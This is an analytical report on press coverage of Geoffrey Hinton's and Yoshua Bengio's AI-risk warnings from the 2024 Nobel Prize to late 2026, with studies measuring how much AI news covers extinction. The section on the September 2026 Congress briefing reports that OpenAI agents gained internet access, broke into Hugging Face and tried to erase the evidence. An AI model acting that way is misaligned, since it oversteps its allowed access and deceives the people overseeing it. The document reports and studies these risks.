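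## Hinton's and Bengio's warnings after the 2024 Nobel Prize

By the autumn of 2024, Hinton had been warning for a year and a half that AI might take control from people. Reporters already knew the warning, his nickname and the story of how he left Google. That familiarity might have reduced the coverage, but on 8 October the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the Nobel Prize in Physics to him and John Hopfield, a physicist at Princeton, and newsrooms around the world had to write about him again that day.

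### How the warning got into reports of the prize

The academy honoured research on neural networks from the 1980s, when Hinton had no such fears. When a reporter asked Bengio whether the committee might have taken the warnings into account, he dismissed the idea, saying that "we're talking about very early work when we thought that everything would be rosy" (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2024).

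The Associated Press nevertheless added the danger to its opening sentence as the day went on. In the version ABC News published as *Nobel Prize in physics awarded to two scientists for machine learning discoveries*, that sentence covers only the discoveries. In Lincoln Daily News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics* (2024), it adds that machine learning "also creates new threats to humanity, one of the winners said". Newsday's version mentions the threats but omits "one of the winners said", so Hinton's opinion reads as a fact. This version is probably the latest of the three, since it includes Hopfield's remarks at a Princeton news conference.

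Hinton himself gave reporters a warning to quote when he spoke by telephone from California to the academy's press conference. He said AI would be wonderful in many respects but that people had to worry about it getting out of control. Somebody then asked Ellen Moons, the chair of the physics committee, about such concerns, and she agreed that the technology's rapid development had raised them. The Reuters report, which China Daily published as *Nobel physics prize 2024 goes to AI pioneers Hopfield and Hinton* (2024), treated the earlier coverage of Hinton as part of his biography, introducing him as someone who "made headlines when he quit his job at Google last year".

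Other outlets focused on the contrast between Hinton's award and his fears. Popular Science, for example, ran the headline *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*. The news site Semafor covered the event in only a few paragraphs but included both his departure from Google and his new warning.

The press conferences also led to news stories the next day. The Jersey Evening Post (2024) focused on Hinton's call for companies to do more safety research, while Fortune (2024) focused on his remark that he was proud one of his students had "fired Sam Altman". He meant Ilya Sutskever, who, as a member of OpenAI's board, had helped remove Altman for a few days in November 2023.

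Hopfield is a useful comparison with Hinton because he shared the prize and was also worried about AI. He had signed early petitions for strong control of the technology. At the Princeton news conference he brought up Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a Nobel-winning physicist accidentally causes an apocalypse. The remark was very quotable, but Newsday reported it well down the page, and Reuters, Semafor and Popular Science quoted no warning from him. The prize alone was therefore not enough to make a laureate's fears news. Hopfield was 91 and had not resigned from anything in protest, and the work the academy honoured came earlier in the history of today's chatbots. Reporters could also draw on Hinton's earlier warnings.

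### How long a Nobel Prize holds attention

*The half-life of a “teachable moment”* (Baram-Tsabari and Segev, 2015) tracked public interest in the Nobel laureates announced from 2004 to 2011, using Google Trends to measure searches for each winner and the number of Google News items to measure media attention. Searches fell by half by the day after the announcement, and interest lasted no longer than a week on average. News coverage declined more slowly and sometimes picked up again around the time of the next year's prizes.

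The researchers later said that searches halved with each additional day. If that held exactly, a winner announced on a Tuesday would attract 1/128 of the original searches on the following Tuesday (2⁷ = 128), or less than 1 per cent.

Their second study, *Global and local "teachable moments"* (Baram-Tsabari and Segev, 2018), compares searches for prize winners with searches for their discoveries. They chose one laureate from each of nine science prizes awarded between 2012 and 2016, and ten scientific terms from the announcements, and collected weekly search figures for 260 weeks. They define "half-life" as the time searches take to fall to half of their peak, and calculated it by counting the weeks in which searches were above that level. The average half-life was 1.1 weeks for the laureates' names and 36.8 weeks for the scientific terms.

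A name can't score below 1 because the peak week always counts, so 1.1 means that interest had usually collapsed by the second week. Many searches for the scientific terms seem to have come from students, since they rose each September and fell in the holidays. The much higher figure for discoveries therefore doesn't mean that the prize made people curious for eight months.

This research applies poorly to Hinton, who was already famous when he won. Baram-Tsabari and Segev chose science laureates because the public seldom knows them beforehand, and excluded the peace and literature prizes because many of those winners were already famous. Searches also measure what readers want to know, but this report is about what editors choose to print, and only the earlier study has data on that.

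Some of their other findings do match Hinton's case. Winners attract more interest in their home countries, especially countries that seldom win. Turkish searches for Aziz Sancar, a chemistry laureate born in Turkey, far outnumbered those for the two men who shared his prize. Hinton lives in Canada, where he was on the front pages of the *Toronto Star* and the *Globe and Mail*, according to the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*. Searches for the prize rise again slightly in December, when the winners receive it.

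Hinton used that second occasion, his *Banquet speech* (Hinton, 2024) in Stockholm on 10 December, to list short-term risks such as surveillance, phishing and engineered viruses, and then turned to digital beings more intelligent than people. He had often said that nobody knew whether humans could stay in control. His newer claim was that there was now evidence that companies seeking short-term profits would not put safety first. The audience included the Swedish royal family. The speech's last sentence was short enough for a headline, and Hemmadi quoted from it in the title of *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech* (Hemmadi, 2024). The Canadian radio station CJME also reported the speech and reminded its audience that Hinton had left Google to speak more freely.

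The prize also led more reporters to seek out Hinton. University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), published two months after the announcement, describes a "torrent" of requests from the media and podcasts, and says a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom. Universities have an interest in promoting their laureates, so the article is weak evidence of how many requests he received. In the same article, Hinton said the prize would "be useful when I talk about AI risks" because people would take him more seriously. On the night he won, he had expressed a narrower hope to the Nobel Prize website, that he would be more credible when he said language models understand their own words.

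Although searches soon declined, reporters were still introducing Hinton as a Nobel laureate in September 2026, nearly two years after the prize, and they usually added that he had quit Google. Neither fact was news by then, but together they let reporters explain in one sentence why anyone should listen to him.

### A number, an institute and a duke

Between the prize and the autumn of 2026, Hinton and Bengio kept returning to the news with something added to the old warning.

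Hinton's estimate of the risk of human extinction made news in late December 2024. *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, which the *Irish Examiner* reprinted from the *Guardian*, reported that he put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years, where he had previously said 10 per cent. When a BBC radio interviewer asked whether he had changed his mind, he began his answer with "Not really".

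The headline was defensible because the middle of Hinton's range had risen to 15 per cent, but the change was much smaller than "shortens odds" implies. In March 2023, he had told CBS that the chance was somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, which gave reporters no useful figure to compare with later answers. Once he had named a figure, they could report any later answer as a rise or a fall. Hinton had also just won a Nobel Prize, although it was for work unrelated to forecasting.

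He repeated the range on *CBS Saturday Morning* in April 2025, and added new comments about timing and about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Fortune reported that he found their acceleration particularly frightening, and that he thought AI with human-like abilities might arrive in ten years or less. Two years earlier, he had told the same programme 20 years or less. That August, at a conference in Las Vegas, he suggested a new and unusual remedy, which was to build AI with something like maternal instincts so that it would care for people. CNN and others covered the idea widely.

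In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors. It aims to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could also estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* both interviewed him.

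Bengio had made much the same argument about machines with their own goals in his May 2023 essay on rogue AI, which seems to have produced almost no news. The launch gave reporters a date, a sum of money and an organisation to describe, and he could now offer a solution. He was also better known by then, and the press was writing more about AI, so the launch itself doesn't explain all of the extra coverage.

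In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed another statement from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe. Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, also signed it. Even after Hinton's Nobel Prize, editors at the Associated Press and the *Guardian* picked out the most famous signatories, putting the couple in their headlines. The Associated Press left the scientists out of its headline, while the *Guardian* called them "AI pioneers" in its own.

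### Congress, September 2026

On 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra were also guests. Cotra had investigated a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had gained access to the internet, broken into the platform and tried to erase the evidence.

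Two reports published six days before the meeting, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) and Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026), named Sanders but not Hinton in their headlines. Headlines after the meeting named Hinton instead, because he had provided a quotation.

No reporter was in the room, so the coverage depended on what people said as they left. Asked how long Congress had to set up safeguards, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." This widely reported remark was an answer to a question, as were Hawking's sentence in 2014 and the figure of 10 to 20 per cent. NBC News reported it, and other outlets based their stories on NBC's report. These stories included NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) in India and,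 in South Korea, SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which also drew on Agence France-Presse. The Greek edition of HuffPost was still covering the remark on 22 September, in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026).

Hinton's warning had a new audience, and it had become more urgent. In October 2023 he had told Business Insider that AI might become a real threat in five to 20 years or much later. Now he said that AI was designing better AI and that many researchers expected superintelligence within a few years. Events had also given his warning some support. He pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which he called a "little Chernobyl".

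Politicians added conflict to the story. SBS reported that almost everyone who attended the briefing was a Democrat, although Sanders had invited both parties. The one Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species should be taken seriously. Sanders announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Party leaders had already reopened talks on AI rules because of the Hugging Face attack, and two members of the House had proposed a law requiring developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Hinton was therefore speaking on a subject political reporters were already following, and the same briefing might have received little coverage in a quieter month.

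### The intelligence explosion paper

Twelve days later, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose more than 20 authors included Hinton and Bengio. The paper describes a feedback loop much like the one I. J. Good imagined in 1965, in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers and help to build better systems, which then do the work faster. A few thousand people now do this research at the leading companies. Because software can be copied, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers and might compress years of progress into months.

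The idea was six decades old, but the evidence was recent. Anthropic had reported in August that its systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The group of authors was also new, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose letter of April 2023 Metz had covered in one paragraph of his article on Hinton.

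Reporters could emphasize either the scientists or the companies, as they could with the extinction statement of May 2023, when none of seven news headlines named Hinton or Bengio. This time the scientists were more prominent. On Axios, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) credited "AI pioneers" in its headline. The Next Web illustrated *“The window for action may close”* (Stan, 2026) with a portrait of Hinton, and its summary named him and Bengio before "scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic". In Romania, HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* followed the *Guardian*'s report and attributed the worry to the "AI godfathers".

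A week later the Greek technology site InfoCom credited only "researchers" in its headline, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026). The article's first sentence named "the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton", followed by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Bengio. HotNews.ro called Hinton a Nobel laureate and Bengio a Canadian computer scientist. Both had won the Turing Award, but the Nobel gave Hinton a label that most readers recognise, and Bengio has no equivalent.

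Four reports are a small sample, and the comparison with 2023 isn't exact because Sam Altman signed the earlier statement. The company authors named in these reports were a chief scientist, a co-founder and a senior researcher, who were important in the industry but much less famous than its chief executives. Editors may have led with the godfathers because nobody more powerful was available.

### People who left with less fame

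Other insiders had also left AI companies and warned about them, though none had Hinton's standing. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he and Sutskever had led a team working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. He wrote on X that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had presented a new model, GPT-4o, that week, so technology reporters were already writing about the company, and many reported his posts the same day.

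Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left the month before, attracting little attention. He drew coverage when Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, and he later told the *New York Times* that this put about $1.7 million at stake, most of what he and his family owned. Altman apologised for the clause, and OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares. Kokotajlo had still risked far more money by refusing to sign than Hinton did by retiring at 75.

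Much of that coverage was about contracts and Altman's conduct, just as most reports on Gebru had been about her dismissal. Reporters had documents to check and a company to question, as they had with Haugen's story but not with Hinton's. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The employees had the inside knowledge and took the risk, but they evidently still thought the founders' names would help.

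In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape human control, and newspapers and podcasts interviewed him about it at length. By then he was a source in his own right, because journalists could ask him about his forecast as well as his departure.

The case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, is closer to Hinton's in one respect. He reportedly warned that AI could kill all humans, so the story was more about the danger than about his treatment at work. The Indian broadcaster NDTV emphasised that he had left before he earned the right to keep his shares in the company, which showed even readers who had never heard of him what he had given up. Giving up money may, like a Turing Award, give reporters a quick reason to take a stranger seriously.

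The word "insider" had also become a credential. On 9 September 2026 a Common Dreams headline, *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026), referred to "Existential Warnings From AI Insiders" without naming any of them. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a single letter. A letter that large can be news, but it has no obvious person to interview, and most people who sign such letters stay in their jobs. By Galtung and Ruge's reasoning, a single researcher who quits is an easier story to cover.

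Defectors can therefore draw coverage without a founder's standing, as Gebru and Lemoine already had. The main difference in the 2024 and 2026 stories is that editors had come to see the risk itself as a subject. Fame still seems to affect later coverage, since Hinton could return to the news with a remark outside a meeting room, while Leike and Kokotajlo needed a new job, a letter or a forecast. Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles about any of these departures, so it isn't possible to say how close the most widely covered one came to the coverage of May 2023.

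### When the company chiefs warn

Hinton's and Bengio's strongest competition for news coverage in 2026 came from the heads of AI companies. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with him within days. In its report on the explosion paper, HotNews.ro mentioned that both men's companies had accepted independent evaluators after warning that AI was reaching a critical point for safety. On 23 September the two men briefed the United Nations Security Council. A week earlier, Hinton had spoken at a private meeting that nearly all Republicans skipped.

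Chief executives can act on their own warnings, an advantage the Nobel Prize didn't give Hinton. When Amodei says that development should slow down, a reporter can ask whether Anthropic will slow down and write a second story about the answer. But executives also face the suspicion, voiced by critics in 2023, that their warnings are advertising. A reporter who wants to know whether to believe Altman or Amodei therefore has a good reason to call a scientist who doesn't run a company.

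So far, the chiefs seem to be sharing the coverage with the two scientists more than displacing them. In the handful of reports from late September, the chiefs led the news when they announced decisions, and the scientists led it when the story was a judgement about the danger. Even this may depend on timing, since the audience for any warning was larger after the Hugging Face attack, whether the warning came from a laureate, an executive or a researcher with unvested shares. The two men could therefore be appearing more often than ever while accounting for a smaller part of the coverage.

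## Which AI risks and experts the news has covered since 2023

Some critics say the attention Hinton and Bengio received made human extinction the main story about AI and pushed aside present harms such as discrimination and job losses. Gebru's supporters said something similar in the month Hinton resigned. Since then, researchers have coded tens of thousands of articles and headlines, which makes it possible to check parts of the claim.

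### The claim that extinction took over

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who wrote a book about press coverage of technology companies, calls the coverage an "AI panic". In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she notes that *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023 and highlighted the letters A and I. She thinks editors choose such stories partly because people read them. A *Guardian* writer said his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. A *Financial Times* essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the newspaper's site that day.

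Rasmus Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, summarises the other half of her argument, that stories about extinction divert attention from discrimination, inequality and the energy and water that AI consumes. Gebru and Émile Torres went further in a 2024 article quoted in Sanguinetti and Palomo's *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024). They argued that the people trying to build AI with human-level abilities and the people trying to prevent an AI apocalypse both discourage the public from examining the harm their work already does.

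Weiss-Blatt traces the extinction story to two overlapping movements and their wealthy donors, and does not blame Hinton or Bengio. The movements are effective altruism, whose supporters try to give money where it will do the most good, and rationality, an online community devoted to clearer thinking. In April 2023, before Hinton resigned, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge also complained that alarming visions were overshadowing present harms. So even if extinction did take over the news, his resignation cannot have started it.

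Critics in this argument tend to point to magazine covers and famous headlines, while sceptics tend to count articles. Others care most about whom reporters quote. Extinction could dominate the coverage by one of these measures but not by the others. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies the news media at Northwestern University, has contributed to both sides. Weiss-Blatt quotes him on the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI, and he helped produce the most direct evidence that extinction is a small part of the coverage.

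### The share of articles

That evidence comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a preprint by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They used GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. After filtering out company and technical blogs, they retrieved the full text of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to find the articles that reported actual or possible harms, summarise each harm and categorise the summaries. The model found such harms in 16,312 articles.

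| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

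The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can report several risks. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, or 2.8 per cent of all the AI articles retrieved. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13 per cent of the articles about harms, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Environmental harm was the exception, appearing about a quarter as often as existential risk. Weiss-Blatt is therefore right that it got less coverage than extinction, but a low count does not show that one subject displaced the other.

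GPT-4o made many mistakes. Allaham and colleagues checked its labels against those that two of them had given by hand to 1,060 summaries. It scored 0.60 on a measure that counts both missed items and wrong labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 per cent of the examples they had found by hand, and in some of these more than a third of its labels disagreed with theirs. With errors of that size, the true figure for existential risk could be as low as about 4.5 per cent or as high as about 10 per cent.

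The 7.2 per cent is also an average over 34 months, 16 of which came before Hinton's resignation, so the later share could have been higher. If all 1,180 or so articles on existential risk appeared from May 2023 onwards, but only half of the 16,312 articles in total did, existential risk would account for about 14.5 per cent of the later articles (1,180 ÷ 8,156). Half is probably too few given how quickly AI news was growing, so the actual share was probably lower. It could still have been much higher for a week or two, for example after the extinction statement of 30 May.

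*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, covers six countries with a different set of categories. It uses the same period and database, so it is not independent confirmation. The researchers analysed 12,385 articles from 105 outlets about harms, using seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o scored 0.90 against 300 hand-coded examples, much better than in their other study. The table gives the share of articles in four of the seven categories, and its last row pools all six countries.

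| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | System safety and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
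| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% |
| All six | 12,385 | 36.1% | 33.1% | 20.1% | 19.1% |

Socioeconomic and environmental risks were covered most overall, but only because nearly two-thirds of the articles were American. In Britain, India, Australia and Israel, more articles were about malicious use, such as fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks.

Extinction has no separate category here. Most coverage of it probably falls under system safety, which includes both AI that pursues its own goals and AI that works badly. The other categories aren't limited to present harms. The socioeconomic one includes races between AI developers and governments' failure to regulate them, both of which worried Hinton. Metz's article on his resignation covered faked content, lost jobs, a global race and loss of control, so it could count in several categories. Hinton's warnings may therefore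 have added to the coverage of risks that his critics say he pushed aside.

"Discrimination" also covers a wider range of complaints than the word might suggest. Allaham and colleagues found this risk in 36.1 per cent of articles from right-wing American outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets often meant bias against conservatives, or Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of color. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Gebru's supporters probably wouldn't count all of this as coverage of the harms she studied.

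Right-wing outlets also seem to have been more interested in extinction. Their stories about system safety focused on catastrophe and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable chatbots. Across the 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of right-wing outlets' articles about harms and 6.8 per cent of left-wing outlets'.

A study of earlier articles gives a baseline for judging whether extinction got more coverage after 2023. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles mainly about AI, published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded them by hand. The tone was cautious, and nine in ten articles concentrated on AI's current uses. The most common complaint, in 53 per cent of articles, was that AI did not work well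 enough. A quarter mentioned bias or inequality, five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only "a few" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

Although this study came out in 2026, its articles all appeared before ChatGPT, so it can serve only as a rough baseline. If "a few" means three articles, they made up 1.4 per cent of the sample, and if it means six, they made up 2.9 per cent. The figure for the later and much larger sample was 2.8 per cent, so there is no clear rise. Coverage of economic harms seems to have grown more. Mass job losses appeared in 2.4 per cent of the earlier articles, while economic risks appeared in almost 10 per cent of all the later articles, although that category includes more than job losses.

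João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how journalists at the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil wrote about AI between June 2020 and September 2023. Their main finding was that journalists treated AI's arrival as inevitable and its effects as uncertain. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their article, says that comparing AI to nuclear weapons or climate change was a common theme in all three papers. This is consistent with the counts, because a comparison can recur in every newspaper and still appear in a small share of its articles.

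Jobs, fraud, privacy and discrimination all received more coverage than extinction, so extinction did not become the main AI story by number of articles.

### Headlines and front pages

Counting articles gives a magazine cover the same weight as a short item that few people see. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in a year, including 30 about extinction. Ten of the articles reach the front page, and six of those are about extinction. Extinction is the subject of 3 per cent of all the articles but 60 per cent of those on the front page. Someone who saw only the front pages would reasonably conclude that extinction was the main story about AI.

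In this example, editors put one in five of the extinction stories on the front page but only about one in 240 of the others, so an extinction story was nearly 50 times as likely to get there. For extinction to make up half of the front-page stories, it would need to be about 32 times as likely (970 ÷ 30). Such a large ratio is plausible because many articles about AI are routine business news that would never reach a front page. Among stories about harms alone, 7.2 per cent of which cover existential risk, the ratio would need to be only about 13. None of these studies reports the real ratio.

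If worst-case articles about AI draw five times as many readers as best-case ones, as the figures Weiss-Blatt collected suggest, editors have an obvious reason to display them prominently and may do so often. Hinton's resignation reached the front page of the *New York Times*. But critics tend to remember and cite striking covers, so a list of them can't show how often editors put other AI stories on covers or front pages.

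Sanguinetti and Palomo studied headlines more systematically. They collected 1,682 headlines about AI, published between June 2022 and May 2023 in ten newspapers from Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. They wanted to measure "AI anxiety", the unease that journalists create when they present AI as an alien force beyond human control. They scored each headline on nine features, such as whether it made AI the subject of a human action, referred to the future or mentioned a frightening outcome. They then combined the scores into one index using a statistical method called principal component analysis.

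AI headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 1,409 in the six months after it, and the anxiety index rose by 10.6 per cent. The average for the five national newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, fell by 6.8 per cent, while the average for the five regional ones rose by 61.4 per cent.

Part of the regional rise probably comes from a change in each paper's share of the headlines. *La Voz de Galicia*, the least anxious of the ten, already published many AI headlines before the launch and only about doubled its output afterwards. The *Manchester Evening News* increased its output 27-fold and the *Münchner Merkur* almost 38-fold. *La Voz* therefore made up much less of the regional total, which would have raised the average even if no paper's headlines had become more anxious. Sanguinetti and Palomo individually discuss four regional papers,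 whose increases in anxiety ranged from 16 to 59 per cent, all below the group's 61.4 per cent.

The index is of little use for measuring coverage of extinction. Its feature for frightening outcomes covers machines that escape human control, machines that replace workers, and people who use AI to discriminate or steal. Other features, such as personal pronouns, have more to do with attracting clicks than with danger. The data end in the month Hinton resigned, but they suggest that his resignation did not start the anxious headlines, because both the national and the regional index had begun to fall in March.

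Studies of headlines don't even agree on the general tone. In her essay for Freethink, Weiss-Blatt cites research on British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 per cent were about positive uses of AI. Sanguinetti and Palomo found more positive headlines than negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's launch, although the negative share grew. The difference may come from the choice of newspapers or the software used to classify tone. Sanguinetti and Palomo warn that such software has trouble with headlines like one in *El País* about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women, which could count as good or bad news.

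The risk of extinction may well have dominated the most prominent headlines for some weeks in mid-2023, but the evidence is a handful of examples, and these studies don't show whether this lasted.

### Who gets quoted

Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, says research shows that industry leads AI coverage and that journalists often accept its claims uncritically. He says this is almost the opposite of what many people in the technology industry describe when they complain in private about hostile reporters obsessed with "killer robots". In the 2018 British study he co-wrote, nearly 60 per cent of articles were tied to industry news, and industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. He adds that Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI news and found that most described the coverage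 as largely positive and concerned with economics.

Nielsen concedes that most of this research came before the boom in generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). He also says early work on British headlines after the boom may be closer to Weiss-Blatt's account. His case is therefore stronger for the years before Hinton's warnings than for the period in dispute.

The 208 American articles from 2021 and 2022 show how much the choice of source can matter. Of these, 155 quoted someone who worked for a company, 134 an expert or researcher outside companies, 35 a politician or official, 32 a former company employee and 8 an activist. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product being covered, 71 per cent mainly described benefits, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. The sources may not explain all of this difference,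 since a reporter planning a critical story will look for critics.

Costs outweighed benefits in 56 per cent of the articles that quoted a former company employee, compared with 30 per cent of those that quoted a current one. Vicsek and colleagues give stories about Gebru as an example of the more negative coverage. Seven of the eight articles that quoted activists were mainly about costs. Activists were already this scarce at least ten months before Hinton left Google, so he and Bengio cannot have displaced them. Reporters also relied on a few familiar experts long before 2023.

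Counting industry sources doesn't show whether alarm dominates coverage, because an industry source can also be alarming. Under Vicsek and colleagues' categories, Hinton would probably have counted as a company source when CBS broadcast his remark about extinction in March 2023, and as a former employee when he repeated the warning in May. Altman signed the extinction statement as the head of OpenAI. Coverage that quoted only chief executives would be led entirely by industry but could still be full of warnings, so Nielsen and Weiss-Blatt could both be right about the same article.

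Some researchers see a long-term shift towards quoting people from companies. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Digital Journalism*, links hype to the promises of a "techno-elite" and to journalists' own habits. According to notes on *AI Hype in Journalism*, reporters mostly quoted government officials and administrators when they wrote about automation, but turned to technology executives once they began calling the subject AI.

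Magalhães thinks the coverage has left out people who reject the spread of AI altogether. He told the University of Manchester that journalists had served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to those calling for "radical resistance". Hinton and Bengio hardly represent those people, since both helped create the technology and Bengio is trying to build a safer version of it.

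The available counts support the complaint that reporters seldom quote activists, but not the idea that Hinton and Bengio took their place. None of these studies counts the two scientists or their critics by name, so how often reporters quoted them after May 2023 remains unknown.

### Before and after May 2023

The claim that present harms were "pushed aside" is about change, but none of these studies compares coverage before and after Hinton's resignation. Such a comparison would need both the number and the share of articles about present harms, because the share can fall while the number rises. In the monthly averages from Ryazanov and colleagues, the total rose from 132 articles to 842. If the share about present harms had fallen from 30 to 15 per cent over the same period, the number of these articles would still have roughly tripled, from about 40 a month to about 126.

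Some of the data for a proper test already exists. Sanguinetti and Palomo have published their dated headlines, including 446 from May 2023, so anyone could count how many mention Hinton or extinction in that month and the months before. The articles that Allaham and colleagues collected cover another 17 months, which is long enough to show whether any change lasted.

The Associated Press and *Rolling Stone* both covered present harms alongside Hinton's warnings. If many other reporters did the same, his fame brought some attention to the harms that critics say it obscured. A review of more articles about him could show whether they did.
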